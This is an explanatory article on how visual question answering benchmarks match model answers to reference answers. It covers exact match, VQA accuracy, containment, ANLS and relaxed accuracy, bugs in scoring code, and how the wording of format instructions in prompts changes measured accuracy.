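# Answer matching in visual question answering: how answer format and names affect measured accuracy

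## How a right answer comes to be marked wrong

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. In its short-answer form, a model answers a question such as "How many sheep are there?" in one word or a few. Researchers use the task to test vision-language models, which take images and text and write text. Each test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of images and questions, and its makers supply one or more reference answers to each question that count as correct. A program marks the model's answers by comparing them with the references, and the official score is the average mark.

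Benchmarks usually compare answers character by character rather than by meaning, so a correct answer can be marked wrong. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a photograph of a jet on a runway and the question "What airline is this?" The model reads the livery correctly and answers "Air France", but the benchmark marks it wrong because the reference answer is "Airfrance", without the space.

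Scoring programs ignore some small differences between an answer and a reference. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the benchmark whose scoring methods most later benchmarks adopted. Its program normalises both strings by putting them in lower case, turning number words into digits and removing punctuation and articles. Exact match then accepts an answer only if the normalised strings are identical. "Air France" becomes "air france" and "Airfrance" becomes "airfrance", which still differ because normalisation doesn't remove the space between words.

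In another example from Ye and colleagues, a model asked what a sign says might correctly write "STOP", "Stop", "Stop sign", "The sign says STOP" or "It reads STOP". If the reference is "stop", converting the answers to lower case makes the first two match. "The sign says STOP" becomes "sign says stop" once its article and capitals are removed, and still fails, as do "Stop sign" and "It reads STOP". Current scorers often begin the same way and then loosen the comparison. The default evaluator in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) normalises the answer, looks for the complete reference anywhere inside it, and uses a language model if that search is inconclusive. It would accept all five answers about the stop sign, but it would need the language model to match the answer "air france" to the reference "airfrance".

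A matching rule can produce false negatives, which are correct answers marked wrong, like "Air France", and false positives, which are wrong answers marked right. Exact match is strict, so false positives are rare, but they do occur because the people who write the reference answers make mistakes and disagree. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that answered "yes" to the question "Is the kite flying high enough?" The answer got full marks because four of the ten original annotators had also said yes, but four of five new raters thought it was wrong. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an early review of the field, notes that annotators can even give opposite answers to the same question, such as "left" and "right".

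False negatives lower the score and can also mislead developers, who read through the error pool, the answers that the official rule marked wrong, to learn what a model cannot do. If the pool is full of acceptable answers like "Air France", developers will try to fix visual errors that the model didn't make. Ye and colleagues found that up to half of the pool can be acceptable answers on benchmarks that ask about text in images.

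### From fixed lists to free text

String matching was a sensible choice in 2015 because VQA models of that time picked their answers from a fixed list instead of writing them. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent answers in their data, which covered 82.67% of all answers in the training and validation sets, and trained a network to score each one. The highest-scoring entry became the model's answer. Every entry was a string that annotators had typed, so the model could not wrap its answer in a sentence or add an adjective that no annotator had used. Where annotators favoured one of two synonyms, the model learned to favour it too. The answers were also short, with 89.32% of them a single word.

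Later lists were longer and fitted their datasets even better. For VQAv2, the successor to the 2015 benchmark, a list of 3,129 answers covers 98% of the questions. Such lists fit other datasets much less well. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues calculated the highest score a model could reach on each dataset if it always made the best choice from a given list. With the VQAv2 list, the highest possible score is 92.9% on VQAv2 itself. It falls to 65.1% on Visual Genome, another large collection of questions about photographs, and to 43.6% on VizWiz, whose questions come from blind people asking about pictures they took with their phones.

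Generative models, which write their answers as free text, have no such ceiling because they can produce any word. But without a fixed list, they may word an answer differently from the reference, such as "pizza slices" where the reference has "pizza". The problem gets worse when a model is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, because it keeps the answering style of its training data. For example, a model trained on Visual Genome answered "man on left" to some questions in GQA, a dataset with one reference answer per question. The reference was "man", so the model received no credit.

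Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues measured this effect on two versions of one model, ViLBERT, one that chose answers from a list and one that wrote its own. They sampled 10,000 questions at random from each of three datasets, added 1,440 from VizWiz, and asked five people to judge each response. A response counted as correct if at least four of the five accepted it. Accuracy was as much as 33.5 points higher under human judgment than under automatic string matching, and the version that wrote its answers gained more on every benchmark. The list version usually scored higher under string matching, but the writing version scored higher under human judgment on all four test sets.

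String matching is more reliable when there are fewer ways to write the right answer. A count can be written in perhaps two ways, "4" and "four", while the words on a sign can be written in many. In ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, most answers are numbers or other answers with few possible forms. For *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), two researchers checked a sample of ChartQA answers by hand, and their marks agreed almost perfectly with those of string matching. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.95.

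A low score can also be accurate. *Eye-Q* (2026), a set of picture puzzles that each hide a word or phrase, scores answers by exact match. To check whether this rule was hiding near-misses, the paper measured how close in meaning each failed answer was to its reference, using numerical representations of the two texts. In all four language settings, most failed answers were far from the reference in meaning, so the models had not solved those puzzles.

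### Nine kinds of failure

Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) give the most detailed classification of false negatives in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. They wanted to replace string matching with a language model as judge, so they collected human judgments on about 22,100 answers, 2,450 for each of nine pairings of a model with a dataset. Five raters saw each image, question and answer, but not the reference answers, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. They then compared the raters' judgments with VQA accuracy, the original benchmark's score, which gives credit according to how many of the ten annotators gave the same answer.

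In 3,601 cases, or 16.33% of all answers, at least four of the five raters accepted the answer but its VQA accuracy was below 0.5. These false negatives were between nine and ten times as common as false positives, in which at most one rater accepted an answer that scored above 0.5. There were 379 false positives, or 1.72% of all answers. False negatives make up a much larger share of the errors than of all answers. Neither count includes answers that split the raters three to two.

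Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 of the false negatives by hand, 100 from each of four pairings, into nine kinds. The table gives the share of each kind and an example question with answers that string matching treats as different.

| Kind | Share of the 400 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 34.25% | What are the sticks for? "balance", "pushing", "skating" |
| Too much or too little detail, or too many words | 27.75% | What color are the flowers? "pink", "pink and orange and red" |
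| Synonym | 21.0% | What is the setting of this picture? "field", "plains", "grassland" |
| Broad or bad question, or a generic answer | 18.0% | How many sheep are there? "many" |
| Raters were wrong | 8.25% | none given |
| Same stem or different formatting | 5.75% | What shape is the building? "rectangular", "rectangle" |
| Broader or narrower term | 5.0% | What is in the blender? "vegetables", "carrots" |
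| Model answered "unknown" | 3.75% | none given |
| Question could refer to several objects | 2.0% | What kind of sign is this? "billboard", "street sign" |

The shares add up to 125.75% because one answer can fail in more than one way. For example, "pink" for a bed of pink, orange and red flowers gives too little detail, but it could also count as one of several valid answers. Because of this overlap, adding two rows doesn't show how many answers would be saved by fixing both problems.

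The exact percentages are specific to the models in the study, BLIP-2 and PromptCap, which are long out of date. But the same kinds of failure appear in both earlier and newer work, including the audit by Ye and colleagues. Mañas and colleagues based their categories on those in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* by Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), who inspected 600 questions from GQA and found six kinds of problem. Synonyms and broader terms affected 9.1% of the questions, and multiple correct answers affected 7.0%. In another 6.7%, the reference answer itself was wrong. For example, one question asks whether a door and a logo have the same color. The door is white and the logo is green, but the stored answer is "yes", so a model that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong.

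The row for mistaken raters matters because the analysis treats human judgment as the truth. If 8.25% of all 3,601 cases were raters' mistakes, about 300 would drop out and the rate of false negatives would fall from 16.33% to about 15%. This estimate is rough because the 400 answers came from only four of the nine pairings, but it suggests that outright mistakes by raters do not explain the gap.

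Disagreement among the raters is a bigger problem. Mañas and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even after they removed low-quality work, alpha was 62. Some answers were hard to judge. For a photograph with two ceiling lights in plain view and a third visible only as a reflection, three of five raters accepted "2" as the right count. Two accepted "kitten" as an answer to a question about a cat's breed. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues also found disagreement, with raters splitting three to two on 32% of their questions.

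"Correct" in these studies therefore means that at least four out of five people accepted the answer. This is a reasonable standard, but a different threshold would give different counts. Many questions also have no settled answer, so even a scoring rule that always matched one rater's judgments would not always match another's.

### Four causes

Nine kinds are too many for someone trying to correct a score, and some of them mix problems that need different fixes. Most false negatives have one of four causes: the form of the answer, its level of detail, the name it uses, or a question with more than one right answer.

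The most superficial cause is a difference in form. The answer's content is right, but its wording or format doesn't match the reference, as with "Air France". Ye and colleagues describe a model that was asked where the women's gym is and replied "The women's gym is located in C-5." The reference was "C-5". Another model wrote "Austria and Chile" where the reference was a list of the two countries. A person would readily accept either answer. A program can remove some of these differences without using the image, and a prompt can ask the model for only the answer.

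Differences in level of detail are harder to handle, because the extra words carry information. *PLaMo 2.1-VL Technical Report* (2026) gives "dog" and "brown dog" as a pair that string overlap handles badly. The longer answer is fine if the dog is brown, but if the dog is black, a rule that searches for "dog" inside the answer will accept a mistake. An answer can also have too little detail. "Plane" may be enough for a question about what is in the sky but not for one about the type of aircraft, so the same pair of strings can match for one question and not for another. Mañas and colleagues put detail and wordiness into one category, so their 27.75% does not show how much of the problem is wordiness alone.

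A correct answer can be marked wrong because it uses a different word from the reference. In GQA, the stored answer to "Who is holding the bat?" is "batter", so "batsman" and "hitter" are marked wrong. Looser string rules do not solve this. *ReasonVQA* (2025) reports that "a man" scores zero against the reference "male" even under a rule that accepts partial matches, because neither string contains the other.

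The obvious remedy is to store more names for each answer. Luo and colleagues used dictionaries and language models to find alternatives automatically, and kept up to six for each reference answer. The accuracy of one model, LXMERT, rose from 60.06% to 64.55% on GQA, but only from 69.98% to 70.80% on the VQA benchmark, which already stores ten people's answers to each question. Automatic lists also bring in wrong answers. One method gave "man" as an alternative to "woman", so Luo and colleagues added a filter to remove such entries. Their final set for "batter" still includes "player", which would also describe the pitcher.

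The last cause is a question with more than one right answer. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, cite the question "Where are the baby elephants?", to which people answered "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". All three can be true at once, but a list of synonyms will not match "right" with "on the grass" because they do not mean the same thing.

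People also score low on questions that allow more than one answer. When Agrawal, Lu and colleagues scored human answers against those of other people in 2015, the human answers scored 83.30% overall, but only 43.56% on questions beginning with "where" and 21.50% on those beginning with "why". A model with a low score on "where" questions might therefore interpret the image as well as a person does. The better remedy is to write questions that allow only one answer, for instance by asking directly for a position.

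The causes of these mismatches often occur together. For each of 44,955 questions on which ten annotators had not all typed the same answer, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked five workers why the answers differed. At least two workers chose ambiguity for 81.3% of the questions, differences in detail for 72.9% and synonyms for 68.3%. More than half of the questions had three reasons by this count. A model can therefore give only the answer, without a full sentence, as the scoring method requires, and still lose the point for writing "Boeing" where the reference has "plane".

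## Choosing the matching rule and computing the score

Most benchmarks come with a matching rule. *evaluate vqa*, a script that scores ten of them, uses VQA accuracy for VQAv2, VizWiz, OK-VQA and TextVQA, and exact match for GQA, OCR-VQA and AI2D. For DocVQA and InfographicVQA, it uses average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which gives partial credit to answers a few characters away from the reference. For ChartQA, it uses relaxed accuracy, which accepts a number within 5% of the reference. A fifth rule, containment, accepts any answer that contains the reference.

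Each matching rule produces different errors. Two programs that nominally apply the same rule can also give different scores because their code differs in its details.

### Exact match and normalisation

Under exact match, an answer counts as correct if it matches any one reference. Programs differ in how thoroughly they normalise the strings before comparing them. For OCR-VQA and AI2D, *evaluate vqa* only strips spaces from both ends and converts the strings to lower case. "Dog" then matches "dog", but "a dog" and "dog" with a full stop do not.

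The original VQA benchmark cleans its strings more thoroughly. Its website lists the steps in VQA's *Results Format Overview*. The scoring code, in the copy that aagrawal (2022) gives in *vqa eval*, applies them to the model's answer in this order:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Turn line breaks and tabs into spaces | |
| Delete punctuation or replace it with a space | "T-shirt" becomes "T shirt", "1,000" becomes "1000" |
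| Delete full stops unless a digit follows | "p.m." becomes "pm", "2.5" stays |
| Put everything in lower case | "STOP" becomes "stop" |
| Turn number words into digits | "two" becomes "2", "none" becomes "0" |
| Delete "a", "an" and "the" | "the sofa" becomes "sofa" |
| Restore missing apostrophes | "dont" becomes "don't" |

The code converts number words to digits only up to ten, so "eleven" does not match "11". The website describes replacing all punctuation except apostrophes and colons, but the code works from a fixed list of 21 characters that omits the dollar, percent, ampersand and hash signs. If a player's shirt has the number 12 on it and the reference is "12", the answer "#12" fails. The list does include the hyphen, and the code treats a minus sign as a hyphen, so it turns "-5" into "5". A model that reads "-5" from a thermometer showing 5 degrees can therefore get full marks.

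The references need the same cleaning as the answer, but aagrawal's copy of the code applies only the punctuation step to them. A reference of "two" can therefore never match, because the code changes "two" in the model's answer to "2". The code skips even the punctuation step when all ten annotators gave the same answer. For example, if all ten annotators and the model wrote "t-shirt", the code changes the model's answer to "t shirt", leaves the references unchanged and gives the model a score of 0. If one annotator had written "shirt" instead, the code would have applied the punctuation step to the references too, and the model's answer would have scored 1.

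Facebook's *m4c evaluator* scores TextVQA and ST-VQA, two benchmarks about text in photographs. It avoids the problem for its accuracy scores by passing answers and references through the same function. Feeding a scorer its own references as answers is an easy way to catch this kind of bug, because each should score 1 under exact match.

This kind of normalisation does not remove grammatical differences. *Visual Question Answering*, a 2025 survey with the same title as the 2016 review, gives the example of a model that answers "dog" where the reference is "dogs". A person might accept this answer, but it would be marked wrong under exact match.

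Some scorers try to cut a sentence down to its answer before comparing it with the reference. For GQA, *evaluate vqa* keeps only the text before the first full stop, comma or exclamation mark, then discards everything up to "is", "are", "a", "an" or "the", and everything from "of" onwards. This works on "The man is on the left.", which becomes "left". But the script searches for letters followed by a space, not for whole words. "Tennis" ends in "is", so "tennis racket" becomes "racket", and "pizza" ends in "a", so "pizza box" becomes "box". The script does not trim the references, so a model that answers "tennis racket" scores zero when the reference is "tennis racket". Trimming also doesn't fix "man on left", the answer that failed against "man" in GQA, because "man" ends in "an" and the script reduces the answer to "on left".

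### VQA accuracy

VQA accuracy is exact match combined with a vote. If k of the ten annotators gave the model's answer, the basic formula is

score = min(k/3, 1)

so an answer that three people gave gets full marks. Published scores use a slightly different calculation, because Agrawal, Lu and colleagues also wanted to score people. A person who is one of the ten annotators has only nine others to agree with. To put models on the same footing, the code leaves out each annotator in turn, scores the answer against the remaining nine and averages the ten results. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) writes this out as

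score = (1/10) × the sum, over the ten annotators left out, of min(matches among the other nine / 3, 1)

If two annotators gave an answer, the code leaves out one of them in two of the ten rounds, so there is one match and the score is 1/3. In the other eight rounds both remain and the score is 2/3. The average is (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.3 for one matching annotator, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more. A custom scorer that uses only the basic formula would give 0.33, 0.67 and 1 for one, two and three matches, so its totals will be a little higher than the official ones.

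Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa, and the question is what the cat is lying on. Seven annotators wrote "couch", two wrote "sofa" and one wrote "futon".

| Model's answer | After normalisation | Matching annotators | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| couch | couch | 7 | 1.0 |
| the sofa | sofa | 2 | 0.6 |
| futon | futon | 1 | 0.3 |
| brown sofa | brown sofa | 0 | 0 |

"The sofa" loses 0.4 because most annotators used another word for the same object. "Brown sofa" is the most informative answer but scores 0. "Futon" scores 0.3 whether or not the object is a futon, because one annotator gave that answer and a wrong annotation counts as much as a correct one.

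EvalScope's *VQAv2*, the documentation of a current evaluation toolkit, shows the same pattern in a real question, "Where is he looking?" The ten reference answers are "down" seven times, and "at table", "table" and "skateboard" once each. The answer "table" scores 0.3, and so does "at the table", because the code deletes the article. If the code also deleted the preposition, "at table" and "table" would count as the same answer, and either response would score 0.6. "At the skateboard" scores zero. All of these answers could be true of one person looking at a skateboard on a table.

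EvalScope reports a second score for the same benchmark, a normalised exact match against all the available answers, which gives "skateboard" full marks instead of 0.3. Exact match gives full credit for matching any of the ten reference answers, while VQA accuracy gives less credit when few annotators gave that answer. Neither score is inherently right, because the choice between them depends on how far one trusts a single annotator's answer.

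Because people word their answers differently, even a perfect model cannot reach 100%. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues counted an average of 2.70 different answers per question on real photographs. If all ten people wrote something different, the best possible score on that question is 0.3. The rule also works poorly for longer answers, since people rarely type the same phrase twice. The 2016 review *Visual Question Answering* reports that 27% of the answers in Visual7W, another set of questions about photographs, have three or more words, and says VQA accuracy is unlikely to help much there.

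Its false positives arise because an answer needs only four matching annotators for full marks. If six people say "yes" and four say "no", both answers score 1, a case the 2016 review singles out. Because of this rule, a program that answers "yes" to every question without looking at the image scores 70.81% on the yes/no questions, although "yes" makes up only 58.83% of the annotators' answers to them. The baseline for a yes/no score is therefore about 71%, not 50%.

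Collecting ten answers per question is also expensive, as the 2025 survey notes. Many later benchmarks store only one or two reference answers, so a program has no vote to use when the wording differs. Their makers looked for more lenient ways to compare two strings.

### Containment

Containment gives 1 if the normalised reference appears inside the normalised answer, and 0 otherwise. It accepts full sentences, so "The women's gym is located in C-5" passes against "C-5". It still rejects synonyms and answers with an extra space, as in "Air France".

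Two papers can both report a "substring" score but search in opposite directions. *ReasonVQA* looks for the model's answer among the words of the reference, rather than the reverse. This suits models that answer too briefly, but it leads to the opposite error, accepting "York" when the reference is "New York".

The search can also work on letters or on whole words. A search on letters finds "male" in "female", "4" in "14" and "no" in "not sure". To prevent such matches, Ye and colleagues require the reference to appear as a whole word or phrase, and they apply the check only to references longer than three characters. The length limit further reduces the risk of false matches, but it excludes references such as "no", "12" and "red". It also excludes "C-5", so their check does not accept the answer about the gym. They present the result as a lower bound on the number of acceptable answers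 that the official rule rejects, and it is best used that way.

Whole-word matching does not stop the more serious false positives, which come from answers that mention the reference without asserting it. Against the reference "couch", all of these pass:

- "It is a couch, a bench or a bed."
- "It is not a couch."
- "It looks like a couch, but it is a bed."

The first answer hedges and the other two are wrong. A model that listed every colour would pass every question about colour, so the rule rewards long answers. Ordinary replies can benefit too. Ye and colleagues quote a model's reply to a question about when support for legalisation peaked. The reply, that support "reaches the peak in 2014 with 52%", is correct. But it would also pass if the question had asked for the percentage, or if the model had confused the two numbers, because it contains both.

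Scorers that combine containment with a language model often use the model to check only the answers that containment rejects, so they miss wrong answers that contain the reference answer. The evaluator in *Beyond Modality Preference*, for example, uses its language model to find correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. But if the reference is "couch", it accepts "It is not a couch" without consulting the model, because the search has already found the word.

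Two easy precautions remove much of the risk. One is to search only a short final answer, such as the last line, which EvalScope asks models to begin with "ANSWER:". The other is to send any answer that contains "not", "or" or a second candidate to a person or a judge model, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same. Without these precautions, containment is better for finding answers to re-examine than for computing an official score.

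### ANLS

ANLS tolerates small differences in spelling. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito et al., 2019) introduced it with ST-VQA, a dataset whose questions are all about text in the image. Models at the time used a separate program to read the text, and it often got a few characters wrong. A model could pick out the right sign and still answer "Exlt 2" instead of "Exit 2". Biten and colleagues wanted to give such answers partial credit.

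The calculation starts with the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance: the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a number between 0 and 1, written NL. The similarity of an answer and a reference is then

similarity = 1 − NL if NL is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If a question has several references, the program keeps the highest similarity. ANLS is the average of these values over all questions. The reason for the 0.5 cutoff is that a model whose answer is half wrong has probably chosen the wrong piece of text rather than misread the right one.

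"Air France" in lower case has ten characters, and deleting the space turns it into "airfrance". The distance is 1, so NL is 1/10 and the similarity is 0.9. "The sign says STOP" has 18 characters and needs 14 deletions to become "stop". NL is 14/18, or 0.78, which is over the cutoff, so the answer scores 0. The code "B13" differs from "B12" in one of three characters, so the similarity is 0.67, even though the codes identify different rooms.

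The table lists these cases and a few others with their exact match and containment scores. Both scores use the VQA normalisation on the answer and the reference. The ANLS column uses only lowercasing, as Facebook's code does.

| Reference | Model's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfrance | Air France | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| STOP | The sign says STOP | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
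| 4 | four | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| male | a man | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B12 | B13 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| female | male | no | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| couch | not a couch | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ANLS therefore lowers the score much more for extra words than for a wrong character. When an answer consists of the reference plus extra text, the edit distance is the number of extra characters, so the similarity is the length of the reference divided by the length of the answer. An answer at least twice as long as the reference scores zero. The same extra text lowers the score more when the reference is short. Adding the eight characters of "It says " before a four-letter word gives a similarity of 4/12 and a score of 0, while adding them before a twenty-letter title gives 20/28, or 0.71.

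The false positives are near-misses in which one wrong character changes the meaning. One ST-VQA question asks for the price of bananas per kilogram, and the reference is 11.98 with a dollar sign, six characters in all. A model that leaves out the dollar sign scores 0.83, and so does one that keeps it but misreads the price as 17.98. The same problem affects dates, telephone numbers and product codes, and a wrong digit lowers the score less in longer strings. Partial credit made sense for testing whether a system had found the right text, but it makes less sense when the user needs the exact value.

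The paper and the code also differ at the cutoff itself. An answer with an NL of exactly 0.5 scores 0 under the paper's formula but 0.5 in Facebook's code, which keeps any similarity of 0.5 or more. This case is common with short answers. "13" for "12" has one wrong character out of two, and "west" for "east" has two out of four. On a benchmark with many two-digit numbers, the choice of program could noticeably change the total score.

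An ANLS total of 0.90 can mean that nine answers in ten are perfect and the tenth scores zero, or that every answer has one wrong character in ten, so the total is not the percentage of correct answers. To know how often a model is right, readers also need the exact-match score. Facebook's code has a function for each score on ST-VQA.

Biten and colleagues needed few reference answers per question because they had asked for questions with one clear answer in the image. When two annotators gave different correct answers, such as "2" and "Exit 2" for the number of an exit, they kept both. As a check, they collected ten answers each for 1,000 random questions, and the majority agreed with the stored answer in 84.1% of cases, compared with 80.3% for TextVQA, which stores ten answers. One reference is a reasonable basis for scoring questions about reading text, but the disagreement in the remaining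 16% or so of cases is too large to ignore when two models differ by a point.

### Relaxed accuracy

For numbers, the distance that matters is between values, not between characters. *ChartQA* (2022) scores a numeric answer as correct if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.05

and requires an exact match for everything else. If the reference is 100, any answer from 95 to 105 passes. The paper took the rule from PlotQA, an earlier chart benchmark, to allow for small errors in the automatic extraction of data from the chart. Most current models read the chart directly, but the 5% has stayed. *ChartAgent* (2025), which presents a system for answering questions about charts, lists PlotQA, ChartBench and eight other benchmarks and models that use it. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still applies the same formula.

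What counts as a number depends on the code. The function in *evaluate vqa* applies the tolerance if it can convert both strings to numbers. Otherwise it compares them as text, ignoring only capitalization. It converts percentages by removing the sign and dividing by 100, so "45%" becomes 0.45. The answer "0.45" therefore matches a reference of "45%", but "45" does not, because it is 100 times too large. An answer that leaves out the percent sign, or adds one that the reference lacks, is marked wrong even if the model read the value correctly.

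The function cannot convert other formats, such as "1,000", "45 million" or "seven", to numbers, so it compares them as text, and "1,000" does not match "1000". *ChartAgent* standardises the formats before computing the accuracy, for example by turning "seven" into 7.

Years are the rule's best-known false positive because the function treats them like any other number. If the reference is 2019 and the model answers 2010, the error is 9/2019, or 0.45%, far inside the tolerance. Any year from 1919 to 2119 would pass. *EvoChart* (2024), a benchmark of real-world charts, gives the pair 1995 and 2008 as another example. Most charts cover less than a century, so a model could answer a question like "When does support for legalization reach the peak?" with any year on the axis and be marked correct.

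Large counts have a milder version of the same problem. With a reference of 14, the answers 13 and 15 are both about 7% off and fail. From 20 upwards, a count that is off by one passes, and at 100, it can be off by five and still pass. The tolerance is meant for reading values such as the height of a bar and is unsuitable for counts.

The function expects the reference first and the model's answer second, but the script passes them in the opposite order, so the function divides by the model's answer. With a reference of 100, an answer of 95 is then 5/95, or 5.3% off, and fails, while 105.2 passes. The effect is slight, but it is another reason two teams can get different totals from the same model and questions. The 2026 formula sets a tiny minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, while *evaluate vqa* falls back on text comparison when the model's answer is zero, so "0.0" fails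 against "0".

Newer chart benchmarks apply the tolerance only to questions that need it. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the 5% tolerance for ordinary numbers but requires an exact match for years and for multiple-choice and true/false questions. It scores text answers with ANLS. *EvoChart* labels each question "Strict" or "Flex". Strict questions ask for something printed on the chart, such as a labelled value, and allow no error. Flex questions ask for an estimate from an unlabelled bar or line, and allow 5%. The labels take some work to produce, but they match the tolerance to how each chart shows the answer, since the same number can be printed on one chart and only implied by another.

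A 5% tolerance looks generous. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) tested how closely people can estimate values from charts without printed numbers, found that their estimates consistently fell within 2%, and set the tolerance there. The reviewers of *ChartQAPro*'s questions accepted differences of less than 1% among themselves on estimated values. The tolerance may affect models' scores more than their ranking. *ChartAgent* recomputed the results of the top ten systems on ChartBench at several tolerances. Scores rose as the tolerance widened to 10% and 15%, but the paper's own system stayed in first place throughout. This result concerns only the top of the ranking.

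Some numbers need a tolerance because the reference itself is uncertain. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) introduced InfoSeek, whose questions ask for facts about what is pictured, such as the length of an animal or the date of a building. InfoSeek turns a reference of 10 cm into a range from 9 to 11 cm and accepts any answer inside it. If the model also gives a range, the two ranges must overlap by more than 50%. For dates, InfoSeek allows an error of one year because sources often only estimate when historical events happened. That allowance would be wrong for a chart whose axis prints every year.

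### Which rule suits which answer

A strict matching rule works best when a small change to the answer would make it wrong, and a loose rule works best when many different strings are correct. The table applies this test to the common types of answer.

| Type of answer | Suitable rule | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, true or false, a choice letter | Exact match | Mistaken references |
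| Counts | Exact match, after turning number words into digits | Units and extra words |
| Years and dates | Exact match, with a one-year tolerance only if the reference is an estimate | Different date formats |
| Values printed on a chart | Exact match on the number, after removing commas and settling percentages | Rounding |
| Values estimated from an axis | Relaxed accuracy, at 2% to 5% | Mistakes smaller than the tolerance |
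| Codes, room numbers, prices | Exact match | Spaces, hyphens and currency signs |
| Titles and longer text read from the image | ANLS | Two texts that differ by one important character |
| Objects, colours and places in photographs | VQA accuracy with ten annotators | Synonyms that split the vote |
| Full sentences | Extract the short answer, then apply the rule for its type | Lists, hedges and negations |

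The table omits names of people and places because a looser comparison of characters doesn't match them reliably. "NYC" and "New York" share few characters, while two different people can have nearly identical names. Matching names requires stored aliases, and matching synonyms such as "male" and "a man" requires comparing their meanings. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues avoided numerical measures of word similarity in 2015 because those measures tend to group "left" with "right".

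Most benchmarks mix several of these types, so a single rule will be wrong for some questions. *ChartQAPro* and *EvoChart* show that a benchmark can choose the rule for each question. If a benchmark does not label answer types, a program can guess them from the reference answers. A four-digit number between 1800 and 2100 is probably a year, and a mixture of letters and digits is probably a code. The guess will sometimes be wrong, as when a chart shows 1,950 tonnes of wheat, but mistakenly applying a strict rule to that value distorts the score less than applying a 5% tolerance to every year.

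Developers who cannot change the official matching rule can still run a second one alongside it. Exact match and containment take almost no compute to run on the same answers. When they disagree, the answer is either a correct one given in a sentence or a wrong one that mentions the reference, and a person can usually tell which quickly.

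## Telling the model what form the answer should take

Developers can prevent many mismatches by including a format instruction in the prompt, which asks the model for the kind of answer that the matching rule accepts. The most common one is "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", which usually follows the question. A model asked what colour shirt a man is wearing might write "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." and fail exact match. With the instruction added, the same model writes "Yellow.", which becomes "yellow" after normalisation and passes.

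The instruction removes the sentence around an answer, but it does little about synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", which are both single words.

### Where the standard instruction came from

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the sentence in training LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. Developers at the time struggled to make one model good at both conversation and benchmarks. The original LLaVA had learned from conversations, so it did poorly on benchmarks that required a single word. InstructBLIP, a rival whose training data included VQA datasets, could give answers too short for conversation. When a user asked it "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail.", it answered "yes".

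Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the prompts in the training data. A prompt of the form "Q: … A:" doesn't indicate whether the answer should be long or short, so a model that sees many short answers after such prompts learns to answer everything briefly. They added the new sentence to the questions that had short reference answers, and the model learned to answer briefly when the sentence was present.

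The instruction helped on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions that Liu and colleagues had chosen to test output formatting. The MME score rose from 809.6 to 1,197.0 when they added VQAv2 to the training data, and to 1,323.8 when they also added the instruction. On GQA the instruction made almost no difference (47.0 without it and 46.8 with it), and on MM-Vet, which tests open conversation, the score fell from 27.7 to 26.3.

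Training on format instructions seems to help models follow instructions in general. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models trained with format instructions in their data kept more of the underlying language model's ability to follow instructions than models trained without them.

The 2023 sentence has become a convention. *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (2025) uses it word for word in its evaluation prompts for TextVQA, DocVQA, GQA, MME and two other benchmarks, and changes it to "a single number or phrase" for ChartQA. This exact sentence appears many times in LLaVA-style training data. For models trained on that data, a new wording therefore tests both whether the model can follow the request and whether its training data included a similar one.

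### How much the wording changes the score

Ye and colleagues rewrote the prompt in seven ways without changing the question. The table shows the part of each prompt that describes the answer, with the scores of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, on three benchmarks. The ChartQA column covers the machine-generated half of that benchmark, where most answers are numbers.

| Wording | TextVQA | ST-VQA | ChartQA |
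|---|---|---|---|
| "Provide a brief, exact answer." | 25.8 | 40.3 | 67.7 |
| "answer the following question with a short exact response" | 61.2 | 65.8 | 75.7 |
| "provide the exact answer below in as few words as possible" | 83.2 | 76.6 | 94.6 |
| "Reply with only the short exact answer." | 86.8 | 77.2 | 94.6 |
| "Give only the precise short answer." | 85.8 | 76.3 | 93.5 |
| "Answer in one word or number." | 83.6 | 70.3 | 94.6 |
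| "Give only the final short answer." | 89.2 | 79.7 | 95.3 |

The model scores 25.8 on TextVQA with the first wording and 89.2 with the last, although a person would take them as the same request. Ye and colleagues explain that the model gave long answers to the first two wordings. Those two describe a short answer but don't rule out other text. The other five limit the answer with "only", "as few words as possible" or "one word or number". This pattern comes from a single model, which Ye and colleagues treat as an outlier, but adding "only" takes no effort.

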